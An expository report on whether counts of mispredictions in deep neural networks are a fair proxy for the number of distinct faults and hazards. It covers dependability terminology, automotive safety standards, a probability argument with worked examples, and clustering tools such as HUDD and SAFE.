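# Mispredictions as a proxy for faults in systems built on deep neural networks

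## Mispredictions, faults and hazards: what each word means

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Carmakers and their suppliers use DNNs in driver assistance, seat-occupancy sensing and automated driving, where they turn camera images into a steering angle, a list of nearby cars or an estimate of where the driver is looking. Engineers usually test a network by running it on labelled inputs from outside the training set and counting the wrong outputs. They also want to know how many distinct problems the network has and how many dangerous situations it can cause. The count of wrong outputs often serves as a proxy for both. Whether it is a suitable proxy depends first on what "misprediction", "fault" and "hazard" mean, and the literature uses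 these words in several incompatible ways.

In a DNN-enabled system, a deep neural network supplies perception or control, and other components act on its output. In a lane-keeping car, for example, a camera behind the windscreen delivers 30 frames a second, and the network maps each frame to a steering angle. A controller smooths and limits the angles and drives the steering motor. As the car moves, its new position determines what the next frame shows. Suppose the training images included very few unlit roads, and the network outputs 3 degrees of steering on a dark bend that calls for 15.

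Each frame with that 12-degree error is a misprediction, meaning an input on which the network's output is wrong by a stated criterion. If the bend lasts two seconds, there are 60 of them. The fault is whatever in the trained network makes it steer too little on dark bends, and it is the single root cause of all 60 mispredictions and of similar ones on other roads. If the car crosses the lane marking, that is a safety violation, meaning a breach of a requirement on the whole system. The hazard is the vehicle's unintended departure from its lane, a condition that can lead to harm in some operating situations (an oncoming lorry) but not in others (an empty test track). This drive therefore involves one fault, 60 mispredictions and at most one safety violation, since the controller may damp the error or the bend may end before the car reaches the marking. Tests of the network alone on stored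 images will reveal the mispredictions but cannot reveal the violation.

### The classical chain, and where a network breaks it

Dependability engineering, which studies whether people can justifiably trust a computing system's service, settled its vocabulary well before neural networks were used in cars. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault can lie dormant for years until some input, called the activation pattern, makes it active and it produces an error. The error spreads through the component, and if it reaches the interface where the component delivers its service, the component fails.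 That failure is a fault in the larger system, where the chain starts again.

In the lane-keeping car, the chain from fault to error to failure occurs twice, first in the network and then in the car. A misprediction is a failure of the network and an external fault for the controller. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, deliberate or accidental. It also depends on the system's behaviour, since the system may never use the incorrect state or may overwrite it first. In the car, a new steering angle replaces a wrong one after about 33 milliseconds. The 2004 scheme therefore gives a reason to expect more mispredictions than safety violations. It also explains some of the confusion over terms, since the same event is a failure to someone testing the network and a fault to someone testing the car.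 Many papers on DNN testing use "failure" for a single wrong output, but this report uses "misprediction" from here on.

The upper half of the chain, from misprediction to vehicle, carries over fairly well to DNN-enabled systems, but the lower half does not. In ordinary software, a tester can change a suspect statement and see whether the failures disappear. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that a DNN has no such statement, and that engineers can respond to a fault only by retraining. Retraining can shift weights that also serve inputs the network already handles correctly. When these researchers retrained networks on one group of mispredicted images, they included the whole original training set to keep accuracy from falling. Since no separate edit corresponds to each fault, there is no natural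 unit for counting faults.

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network can misbehave even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because a training parameter is badly set or the data are unrepresentative. There is usually no written specification to check the network against, only a label for each example. The word "hypothesized" in the 2004 definition covers the awkward cases, and for a network nearly all cases are awkward.

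### Four meanings of "fault"

The first meaning, used in the example, is a root cause that many mispredictions share. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the word this way, and therefore call it misleading to judge a test set by its number of mispredictions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, also define a fault as the root reason for mispredictions. But they formally define the goal of fault detection as picking, from a large test set, the subset of fixed size on which the network's accuracy is lowest, which is the subset with the most mispredictions, whatever their causes. They acknowledge this gap between the definition and the goal, and also report a count of clusters of similar mispredicted inputs.

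Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, also look for root causes, but they describe them by what the images have in common. For a network that classifies car-seat occupancy, one such cause might be a child seat with a bag in it. A describable condition like this is a failure scenario. It is a property of the inputs, whereas a fault is a property of the network, and the two need not match one to one. For example, darkness and sunglasses could both expose a network's over-reliance on the region around the eyes, and darkness alone could expose two separate weaknesses.

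A second group of researchers uses "fault" to mean a bug. Humbatova and colleagues read 1,059 items from GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and sorted 375 relevant cases into 92 types. The types fall under five headings: the model's structure, the shape and format of its inputs, training, use of the graphics processor, and calls to the programming framework. A follow-up survey asked 21 other developers about 15 categories of bug. For 13 of those categories, at least half of the developers had encountered such a bug. Some of these bugs are silent. One interviewee's program ran even though it had loaded image data with the dimensions in the wrong order.

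"Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the online material, while "wrong labels for training data" came up 12 times in the interviews and once online. These defects are the most likely to make a network wrong on a recognisable type of input, and a search of code repositories would have missed almost every instance.

This meaning is still in use. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses the taxonomy to label the differences between broken and repaired programs, and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to sort faults from existing collections. In one of those collections, the largest category is training settings such as the learning rate. There is no fixed ratio between bugs in this sense and shared root causes. A poor learning rate can lower accuracy on all kinds of inputs without producing a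 distinct family of mispredicted inputs, while one gap in data collection can produce a dozen such families.

Hardware researchers use "fault" in yet another sense. In 2022 Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, studied transient faults, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit during a computation. They simulated this in 30 networks by corrupting the output of one layer per run. They attribute the ordinary wrong answers of an intact network to "algorithmic inaccuracy" rather than to a fault. An error caused by a bit flip will normally disappear when the network runs again on the same image, whereas an intact network that steers too little on a dark bend will do so each time it gets that frame.

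The last meaning is the easiest to count. Chan et al. (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, define a fault type as a pair of labels, the true one and the predicted one, so a handwritten 7 read as a 1 has the type 7 → 1. With *n* classes there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible types, or 90 for the ten digits. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) uses the same definition to score a subset of tests by the share of the full test set's fault types that the subset also exposes.

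The definition is exact but has odd consequences. The maximum is 90 types, whether the network is good or terrible. If a network reads a 7 as a 1 for two unrelated reasons, both errors belong to the same type. A single cause, such as a blurred lens, can produce errors of dozens of types. The definition doesn't apply to a steering network, which has no classes.

From here on, "fault" has the first meaning, a distinct root cause in the network that makes it mispredict a family of inputs. This is the hardest of the four to observe, but it is the one engineers need to count after a test run to know how many separate things to fix.

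### Even the misprediction count rests on a choice

A classifier mispredicts when the predicted class differs from the true one, which anyone can check by comparing the output with the label. Whether an output counts as a misprediction therefore depends on how the classes were chosen. Attaoui and colleagues took a collection of car-interior images with seven classes, including child and infant, and retrained a network on it with three, one of which covers both children and infants. A child classified as an infant is a misprediction under the seven-class scheme but a correct answer under the three-class one.

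The choice is plainer when the output is a number. For a steering network, Attaoui and colleagues count a misprediction when the error exceeds 0.18 radian, or 10.3 degrees, a tolerance they take from earlier work. They list 7,169 mispredicted images for a test set of 45,406. They write "squared error", but their conversion to degrees only makes sense for the plain error, since a squared error of 0.18 corresponds to about 24 degrees. For a network that locates other cars, they count an image when at least one predicted position is more than 10 pixels from the true one. As worded, an image with five misplaced cars counts once, and an image in which the network misses a car altogether may not count.

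Zhang and colleagues avoid picking one steering threshold. They count the errors above each of eleven thresholds, from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5, and report the average. Write *N*(δ) for the number of images with an error larger than δ. The reported figure is then

$$\bar N = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=0}^{10} N(2.5k).$$

An image with an error of 1 degree exceeds only the lowest threshold and adds 1/11 to the total. An error of 6 degrees adds 3/11, and anything above 25 degrees adds a full 1. The total therefore weights each output by the size of its error, rather than simply counting wrong outputs. Nearly every image adds something, because a real-valued output almost never equals its label exactly.

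The two conventions can disagree about which of two networks is worse. Suppose one network is off by 1 degree on 1,000 images, another is off by 30 degrees on 50, and both are exact on the rest. With the single threshold, the first network has 0 mispredictions and the second has 50. With the averaged one, they have about 91 and 50, so the order reverses. Neither convention is wrong, but neither is based on an analysis of what the car does with the angle, so a count of steering mispredictions means little unless the reader knows which thresholds it uses.

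### Hazards in the road-vehicle standards

Three relevant documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) place hazards at the level of the vehicle. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and each document covers hazards with different causes. The older series, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The newest of the three documents still cites its 2018 edition. Under ISO 26262, engineers first identify the vehicle-level hazards and then derive safety goals from them. A safety violation is roughly a breach of one of these goals.

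A camera system can fail to recognise a pedestrian even when no part is broken and the software has no defect. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (first edition, 2022), covers such cases. It addresses hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or shortfalls in performance, and expressly includes those of AI-based algorithms. The standard acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but treats them separately because ISO 26262 addresses departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. The dark-bend problem is therefore a fault in the terminology of DNN testing but an insufficiency under ISO 21448, whose scope excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

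The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a "publicly available specification" in its first edition. It adapts the other two to AI components and covers risk from their output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Three of the four meanings of "fault" (shared root causes, bugs and bit flips) loosely match these three sources of risk. Hazards can't be identified from the AI component alone, and the draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 leaves hazard analysis out of its scope, to be done by engineers working on the whole vehicle.

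A triggering condition links a road scene to a hazard. CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in an online glossary for automated mobility that follows ISO 21448, defines it as specific conditions of a driving scenario that initiate a system reaction, which may lead to a hazardous event. The glossary's example is an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. Unlike a failure scenario, which requires only a wrong output from the network, a triggering condition must make the system react. It need not involve a misprediction, because ISO includes foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while a partly automated system steers.

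The same kind of misprediction can matter a great deal or not at all. Attaoui and colleagues observe that objects in child seats may be very common but produce false alarms, whereas misreading the driver's gaze can keep the system from detecting that the driver is not watching the road. In an example from Laskar and colleagues, a car that classifies a bus as a cab will still brake, but it may not if it classifies the bus as an albatross. Laskar and colleagues found that up to 95% of the misclassifications of intact networks were not safety-critical. They judged this from the labels, on general image collections such as ImageNet, with no vehicle in the loop, so the figure does not measure how many misclassifications would be safety-critical in a real car.

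How often a triggering condition occurs depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. Testers rarely have that distribution. As a stand-in, Zhang and colleagues use an "operational set", a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and estimate accuracy on it from a small labelled sample. If dark bends make up one frame in a thousand for a commuter's car and one in twenty for a night delivery van, the same fault in the same network causes 50 times as many mispredictions per hour in the van.

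## Why the counts come apart: the argument from probability

A single fault can cause 50 times as many mispredictions in a night delivery van as in a commuter's car. A misprediction count therefore depends on both the number of faults in the network and how often the test inputs trigger each one, two factors that elementary probability can separate.

Suppose a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from some distribution, and each misprediction has exactly one cause. Let $p_i$ be the probability that fault $i$ causes a misprediction on one random input. Write $M$ for the number of mispredictions and $D$ for the number of distinct faults that cause at least one of them. Their expected values are

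$$E[M] = N\sum_i p_i, \qquad E[D] = \sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

Each input triggers fault $i$ with probability $p_i$, so $N$ inputs produce $Np_i$ mispredictions from that fault on average. Summing over all faults gives the expected number of mispredictions. One input fails to trigger fault $i$ with probability $1-p_i$, and all $N$ inputs fail to trigger it with probability $(1-p_i)^N$. The fault therefore shows up at least once with probability $1-(1-p_i)^N$, and summing these probabilities over all faults gives the expected number of distinct faults seen. A fault adds to $M$ every time it causes a misprediction but adds at most 1 to $D$.

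If $N = 10{,}000$ and network A has one fault with $p = 0.03$, the tester can expect 300 mispredictions, all from that fault. Network B has twenty faults with $p = 0.0005$ each, so the tester can expect about 100 mispredictions, roughly five per fault. Each of B's faults has only a 0.7% chance of staying unseen, so on average 19.9 of the twenty show up. A therefore produces about three times as many mispredictions as B, even though B has twenty times as many faults to fix. Sampling variation doesn't explain the gap in mispredictions, since the standard deviations of the two counts are only about 17 and 10.

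The two quantities also grow differently with the size of the test set:

| Test inputs | A: mispredictions | A: faults seen | B: mispredictions | B: faults seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 1.0 | 100 | 19.9 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 20.0 |

Adding a fault with $p = 0.0001$ to either network raises the expected count by one misprediction, and about 37% of test sets of 10,000 inputs miss the fault altogether. A fault's expected contribution to future mispredictions, counting only the cases where the test missed it, is $p(1-p)^N$. This peaks near $p = 1/N$, because more common faults rarely go unseen and rarer ones cause few mispredictions. The added fault is therefore close to the worst one to have left after a test of this size. Bishop and Bloomfield derived the same result for ordinary software in continuous time in *A Conservative Theory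 for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A fault with failure rate $\lambda$ survives a usage time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so its expected remaining contribution, $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, can't exceed $1/(et)$, whatever $\lambda$ is. Estimating how many such faults remain is a separate problem.

$M$ alone does not determine the number of faults. A hundred mispredictions in 10,000 inputs could come from one fault with $p = 0.01$, from the twenty faults of network B, or from a thousand faults with $p = 0.00001$ each, about 95 of which would cause at least one misprediction.

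Researchers who test DNNs usually make this argument in words. *CAFD* (2026), which compares ways of choosing test inputs, points out that two test sets with equally many mispredictions can expose different numbers of faults. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) adds that studies of ordinary software testing typically count faults rather than failures for the same reason. Figures from the 2021 study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues fit the argument. Out of 10,000 test images each, their network for handwritten digits mispredicted 1,215 and their network for pictures of clothes mispredicted 1,157. When they pooled these with the mispredicted training images and grouped similar ones, they got 85 groups for the digits and 141 for the clothes. The clothes network had two-thirds more groups despite having fewer mispredicted test images, though the groups are only estimates of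 faults.

### How unequal faults are in ordinary software

Networks A and B differ so much because one fault is 60 times as frequent as the others. In ordinary software the spread is far wider. The classic evidence is a 1984 analysis by Edward Adams of IBM, based on design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, tabulated his data for nine IBM products. They sorted the faults by how many years of use pass, on average, between two failures from the same fault:

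| Years of use per failure | Share of fixes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The right-hand column follows from the formula for $E[M]$. It is each class's share of fixes divided by its years per failure, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. The two classes with the most years per failure make up 61.6% of the fixes but 2.9% of the failures, while the two with the fewest make up 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern hardly varies between products, and the class with the most years per failure always makes up between 31% and 35% of the fixes.

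Even specialists confuse the table's two columns. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, reports that a third of Adams's cases concerned faults that cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. He concludes that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. In the table, however, that third of the faults causes 0.8% of the failures. Ladkin seems to have read a share of faults as a share of failures. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts the share of "5000-year" bugs at more than 60%, which matches the two rarest classes combined rather than the 5,000-year class alone.

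Cobb and Mills used the data to argue for counting failures. They wrote that testers should draw tests at random from expected use, because such tests find the frequent failures first. They calculated that fixing the next fault found this way lengthens the mean time to failure 21 times as much as fixing the next fault found by a method that finds rare and frequent faults equally often. They also considered failures precise and faults imprecise, since programmers who change five places in the code to fix one problem will report five errors. Littlewood makes a related point about Windows, whose average time between failures rose from about 300 hours to about 3,000 even as the program grew and presumably gained faults.

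This is a good argument for using the misprediction count to estimate how often the network will be wrong in use. If the test inputs follow the operational profile, $M/N$ is an unbiased estimate of that rate, and it can be calculated without counting faults. But a low rate is not evidence of few faults, and the estimate is unreliable if the test inputs come from some other distribution.

Results before release can differ greatly from results in use. In *Software Metrics*, Fenton describes a commercial system with many hundreds of modules. In two successive releases, almost all the faults that testers found beforehand were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. Fenton suggests that those modules had been tested more thoroughly, though he had no data on testing effort to check this.

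### Weighting faults by harm

A rate of wrong outputs takes no account of what each one does. To include harm, take each $p_i$ under the operational profile and multiply it by $h_i$, the probability that a misprediction from fault $i$ leads to harm. The risk per input is then

$$R = \sum_i p_i h_i.$$

Suppose a network that detects road users has three faults, with the following invented values:

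| Fault | $p_i$ | Mispredictions per 10,000 frames | $h_i$ | $p_i h_i$ | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels vans as lorries | 0.03 | 300 | 1 in 10 million | 0.000000003 | 3% |
| Misses parked cars behind foliage | 0.0005 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000000005 | 5% |
| Misses pedestrians in dark clothes at night | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 93% |

Confusing vans with lorries accounts for 98% of the mispredictions but the smallest share of the risk. Nearly all the risk comes from missed pedestrians, which make up about one misprediction in 300 and which 37% of test sets would not reveal. A team that halved its misprediction count by retraining on vans would reduce the risk by about 1.4%. If the retraining also raised the rate of missed pedestrians from 1 to 2 per 10,000 frames, the misprediction count would still fall by almost half while the risk nearly doubled.

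A perfect count of faults wouldn't measure risk either. Littlewood cites a British Ministry of Defence study that estimated 1.4 safety-critical and 23 non-critical faults per thousand lines of code in the software of the C-130J transport aircraft. By those estimates, about 94% of the faults were non-critical.

$h_i$ is much harder to estimate than $p_i$. Labelled images are enough to estimate how often a network misses pedestrians, but whether a missed pedestrian is harmed depends on the car's speed, its other sensors and the driver. $h_i$ is also an average over situations that may differ greatly, such as a car park and a main road. $R$ includes only errors that count as mispredictions, so steering errors below the threshold add nothing to it, even if they build up over a bend.

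### Runs of similar inputs

Both formulas require a tester to draw inputs in a way that gives the right average, but the one for distinct faults also requires the draws to be independent. Frames from a video are not independent. If the network misses a pedestrian for two seconds at 30 frames a second, it makes 60 mispredictions about one pedestrian. At 60 frames a second, it would make 120 in the same encounter.

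Ordinary software behaves in a similar way when its inputs change slowly. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) summarises several independent studies which found that inputs causing failures tend to lie next to one another, so the neighbours of a failing input will probably fail too. This observation led to adaptive random testing, which places each new test as far as possible from inputs the program has already handled correctly. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) objected that all the evidence for the method came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. Their objection concerns the method's effectiveness, and failing inputs can lie close together even if spreading out the tests is not worthwhile.

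In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop (1993) plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space around a failure from each of 30 known faults in two Fortran programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. All 30 faults occupied connected regions, often angular and elongated. When he fed the programs inputs drawn uniformly at random, the gaps between failures fitted a constant probability of failure. He then changed the inputs in small random steps, as a real reactor's readings would change. The average failure rate stayed much the same, but failures now came in runs, and the longer a program had gone without one, the less likely the next one became. Bishop noted that the programs were simple and that many of the faults were large ones found during development.

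His analysis also shows that halving the step size along a given path through the input space doubles both the cycles the program spends inside a failure region and those it spends outside, so the failure rate per cycle doesn't change. Doubling a camera's frame rate has much the same effect.

Suppose network B is tested on 10,000 frames of driving, about five and a half minutes at 30 frames a second. Suppose also that the drive consists of 167 separate two-second scenes, and that the network gets either every frame in a scene right or every frame wrong. The expected number of mispredictions is still 100, because expected values add up whether or not the frames are independent. But the tester now has 167 chances to see each fault instead of 10,000, so the expected number of distinct faults seen falls from 19.9 to 1.6. The misprediction count also varies widely between drives. It will be zero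 in nearly one drive in five, and 60, 120 or 180 in most of the others.

Runs of misses also affect the harm. A car that tracks objects from frame to frame can often compensate for a single missed detection, but 60 in a row may leave it no time to brake. Sixty misses in sixty places give the same count as a two-second run of 60 misses, so for video it makes more sense to define $p_i$ and $h_i$ per encounter than per frame.

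### Overlapping causes and blurred boundaries

Real networks can violate the assumption that each misprediction has one cause. Suppose a network has one fault that rain triggers on 3% of inputs and another that darkness triggers on 2%, and that 1% of inputs trigger both. If either fault alone is enough for a wrong output, 10,000 inputs produce 400 mispredictions. $N\sum p_i$ gives 500, which is then only an upper limit. The formula for distinct faults still holds because each of its terms involves a single fault, but a tester who assigns every misprediction to one cause may overlook the other.

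Causes that work only in combination are harder to handle. A network might steer correctly on dark bends and on wet bends but wrongly on bends that are both. If better training on either condition would fix the problem, both are equally causes, and any division of the probability between them is arbitrary. Errors can also cancel. A steering network might have one weakness that pushes the angle 8 degrees to the left and another that pushes it 7 degrees to the right, so the output is off by only 1 degree. Repairing just one of them would increase the error to 7 or 8 degrees. Bishop saw a simpler form of this in the reactor programs, where later steps of the calculation corrected large internal errors and so removed parts of the failure regions.

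Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged. They argue that a bad repair matters little in the long run, because the fault it introduces is soon subject to nearly the same limit as the fault it replaced. That is reasonable when a repair is a local edit, but retraining a network can change every $p_i$ at once.

The boundaries of a fault are also less clear in a network than in a program. In a program, the fault covers exactly those inputs on which the original and corrected versions disagree. In a network, two retraining runs aimed at the same weakness will generally fix somewhat different sets of images, and there is no reason to treat one set rather than the other as the fault. The evidence for compact failure regions comes from ordinary software and may not apply to networks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that adversarial inputs,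 which differ from correctly handled ones by small, deliberately chosen changes, violate the assumption that similar inputs succeed or fail together. Bishop showed that even in a conventional program one defect can produce several separate failure regions if the calculations before it are discontinuous or change direction, and a deep network has many layers of such calculations. According to *TopoMap* (2025), none of the existing studies of faults in deep-learning systems, which mostly collect programming and training mistakes, had tried to characterise the regions of input space that trigger the faults.

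Blurred boundaries between faults change the fault count but not the misprediction count. Suppose another engineer describes network A's single fault, with $p = 0.03$, as 30 narrower faults with $p = 0.001$ each. The expected number of mispredictions is still 300, but the number of faults seen rises from 1 to 30. If the fault is divided into 3,000 faults with $p = 0.00001$ each, the number seen rises to about 285. The misprediction count is the same under every description, which is the precision that Cobb and Mills valued in failures. The fault count is meaningful only once the tester has decided how similar two mispredicted inputs must be to count as having the same cause. Whatever the tester decides, networks A and B can still rank in opposite orders on the two counts.

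## How mispredictions are grouped to estimate the number of faults

Testers usually judge whether mispredicted inputs have the same cause by how similar the inputs are. Software groups similar mispredicted inputs, and the testers count each group, or fault cluster, as one fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues described a widely reused version of this procedure for image classifiers in 2021 and called the result an approximation. Nearly every step involves a choice that can change the count.

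### The procedure, step by step

Every image that a trained network mispredicted, in either its training set or its test set, was kept for clustering. Including the training set gives the clustering more mispredictions to group, since a weakness that shows up twice in the test set may show up a dozen times in a larger training set.

The researchers next measured how similar the images were to each other. They passed each image through VGG-16, an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures. They recorded 512 activations from the layer after the last convolutional layer and rescaled each to run from 0 to 1. These activations respond to features such as shapes and colours. Comparing pixels works badly, because shifting a handwritten 7 slightly to the left changes many pixels but not the digit. VGG-16 is not the network under test,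 so the tested network may mispredict two images with similar VGG-16 activations for different reasons.

They then added the true and predicted labels as two more features, so that a 7 read as a 1 and a similar 7 read as a 9 lie further apart. The effect depends on how testers encode the labels. If they use the numbers 0 to 9, predictions of 1 and 9 are eight units apart, while predictions of 1 and 2 are only one unit apart. These distances don't reflect why the network erred, and they can easily outweigh differences between image features that range only from 0 to 1.

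With 514 features per image, the points are so thinly spread that clustering algorithms have difficulty finding boundaries between groups. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) reduces the number of dimensions by linking each point to its near neighbours, then arranging the points in a space with few dimensions so that the links stay as similar as possible. It sets the linking radius separately for each point, from the distance to that point's *n*th neighbour. As Attaoui and colleagues note in their 2023 comparison of clustering methods, UMAP therefore doesn't preserve density well, which is a drawback because the next step defines clusters by density. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older alternative, keeps the directions in which the data vary most. It preserves density better but can miss curved structures.

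DBSCAN, a common density-based algorithm, has two settings, a distance ε and a number MinPts. A point is a core point if at least MinPts points, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, as do other points within ε of a core point. Everything else is a noise point. Suppose seven mispredicted images lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 20:

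| ε | MinPts | Clusters | Noise points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The same seven mispredictions can thus count as two faults, one or none. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN that tries a range of ε values and keeps the clusters that persist longest as ε shrinks. It can find both tight and loose clusters in the same data, but testers must still set a minimum cluster size. If the minimum is ten, seven mispredictions caused by one fault can't form a cluster of their own.

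To choose the settings, the researchers tried several combinations and compared their scores. One was the Silhouette score. For a single point it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. In the first row of the table, the image at position 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, so *s* = 0.8. The average over all clustered points lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. The other score, DBCV (Density-Based Clustering Validation), has the same range and compares the density inside clusters with the density between them. Both scores describe the geometry of the clusters and contain no information about why the network failed. Testers who compute them on UMAP's output also reward tight packing, which one of UMAP's own settings controls.

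There were too many images to inspect one by one, so the researchers also looked at plots of the feature values in the clusters, and most clusters showed a common pattern. They then deleted the noise points and counted the clusters. They treat this number as the minimum number of faults detected, because noise points may come from faults that have no cluster. However, it is a minimum only if no fault has been split over several clusters, and the clustering scores can't rule out such splits.

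### HUDD and SAFE

Grouping mispredictions by cause came from work with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensing systems, and was first meant to save engineers time. Engineers could already produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced an output, but they had to look through thousands of heatmaps to find what the mispredictions had in common. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presented HUDD, a tool that groups the heatmaps automatically, so an engineer only has to look at about five images per cluster.

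HUDD looks inside the network under test. It starts from the output and passes a relevance score back through the layers, with each neuron dividing its score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed to it in the ratio 2 to 1, they receive 4 and 2. The result for a layer *L* and an image *a* is a table of relevance scores, $H_a^L$. HUDD rescales all tables for that layer to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest scores found in any of them, and computes the distance between two images as

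$$d_L(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j\left(\tilde H_a^L[i,j]-\tilde H_b^L[i,j]\right)^2},$$

where $\tilde H$ is the rescaled table. Two images are close if the network relied on the same neurons to a similar degree, even if the images look different.

The clustering starts with each image in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To decide how many clusters to keep, HUDD computes the weighted intra-cluster distance for each possible number *k*:

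$$\mathrm{WICD}(L) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|C_j|}{|C|}\,\mathrm{ICD}(L,C_j).$$

Here ICD is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster $C_j$, and $|C_j|/|C|$ is that cluster's share of all mispredicted images. WICD drops steeply as *k* rises and then levels off, and HUDD chooses the *k* where the curve bends. It does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD.

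The layer with the lowest score, which Fahmy and colleagues regard as having the most cohesive clusters, may score low partly because it has more clusters or fewer neurons. The cluster shares already add up to 1, so the extra division by *k* halves the score of a layer with 20 clusters relative to an equally cohesive layer with 10. Distances also grow with the number of neurons. In AlexNet, the design of most of the networks they tested, the eighth layer gives a table of 43,264 entries and the tenth a table of 4,096. If entries typically differ by the same amount in both layers, distances in the eighth are 3.25 times as large, and rescaling the entries does not correct for this.

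Two years later, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) replaced HUDD's heatmaps with features from VGG-16. Carmakers' suppliers often buy networks they can't modify, and adding relevance scores to a network is difficult even when they can. Their tool, SAFE, needs only the mispredicted images. It reduces the 512 features to 256 with PCA and clusters the images with DBSCAN. To set ε, it sorts the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour and takes the value at which they start to rise sharply. In the example of seven images, six distances are 1 and the last is 13, so ε would be 1. SAFE then picks the MinPts value with the highest Silhouette score.

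The researchers ran both tools on networks for the same six tasks. For five of them, they trained the network ten times for SAFE, each time with a different division of the images into training and test sets. HUDD was too slow for that, so its figures come from one training run:

| Network's task | Mispredicted images (HUDD run) | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 25 (14–31) |
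| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 26 (21–33) |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 24 (20–30) |
| Positions of facial features | 1,554 | 71 | 64 (one run) |
| Glasses or no glasses | 838 | 14 | 2 (2–2) |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 9 (7–12) |

The gaze network made over ten times as many mispredictions as the one for open and closed eyes, yet each tool found about the same number of clusters for both networks. That fits the argument that the number of mispredictions is a poor guide to the number of faults. But the tools' cluster counts differ from each other, by a factor of seven for glasses. HUDD's count for facial features is high because it ran the clustering seven times, once for each part of the face, and found about ten clusters per part.

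The cluster count was also less stable than the misprediction count. Across the ten gaze networks, mispredictions ranged from 4,967 to 6,290, a factor of 1.3, while SAFE's clusters ranged from 14 to 31, a factor of 2.2. Some of the variation in clusters may reflect real differences between the networks, but a tester who has trained only one network can't tell how much.

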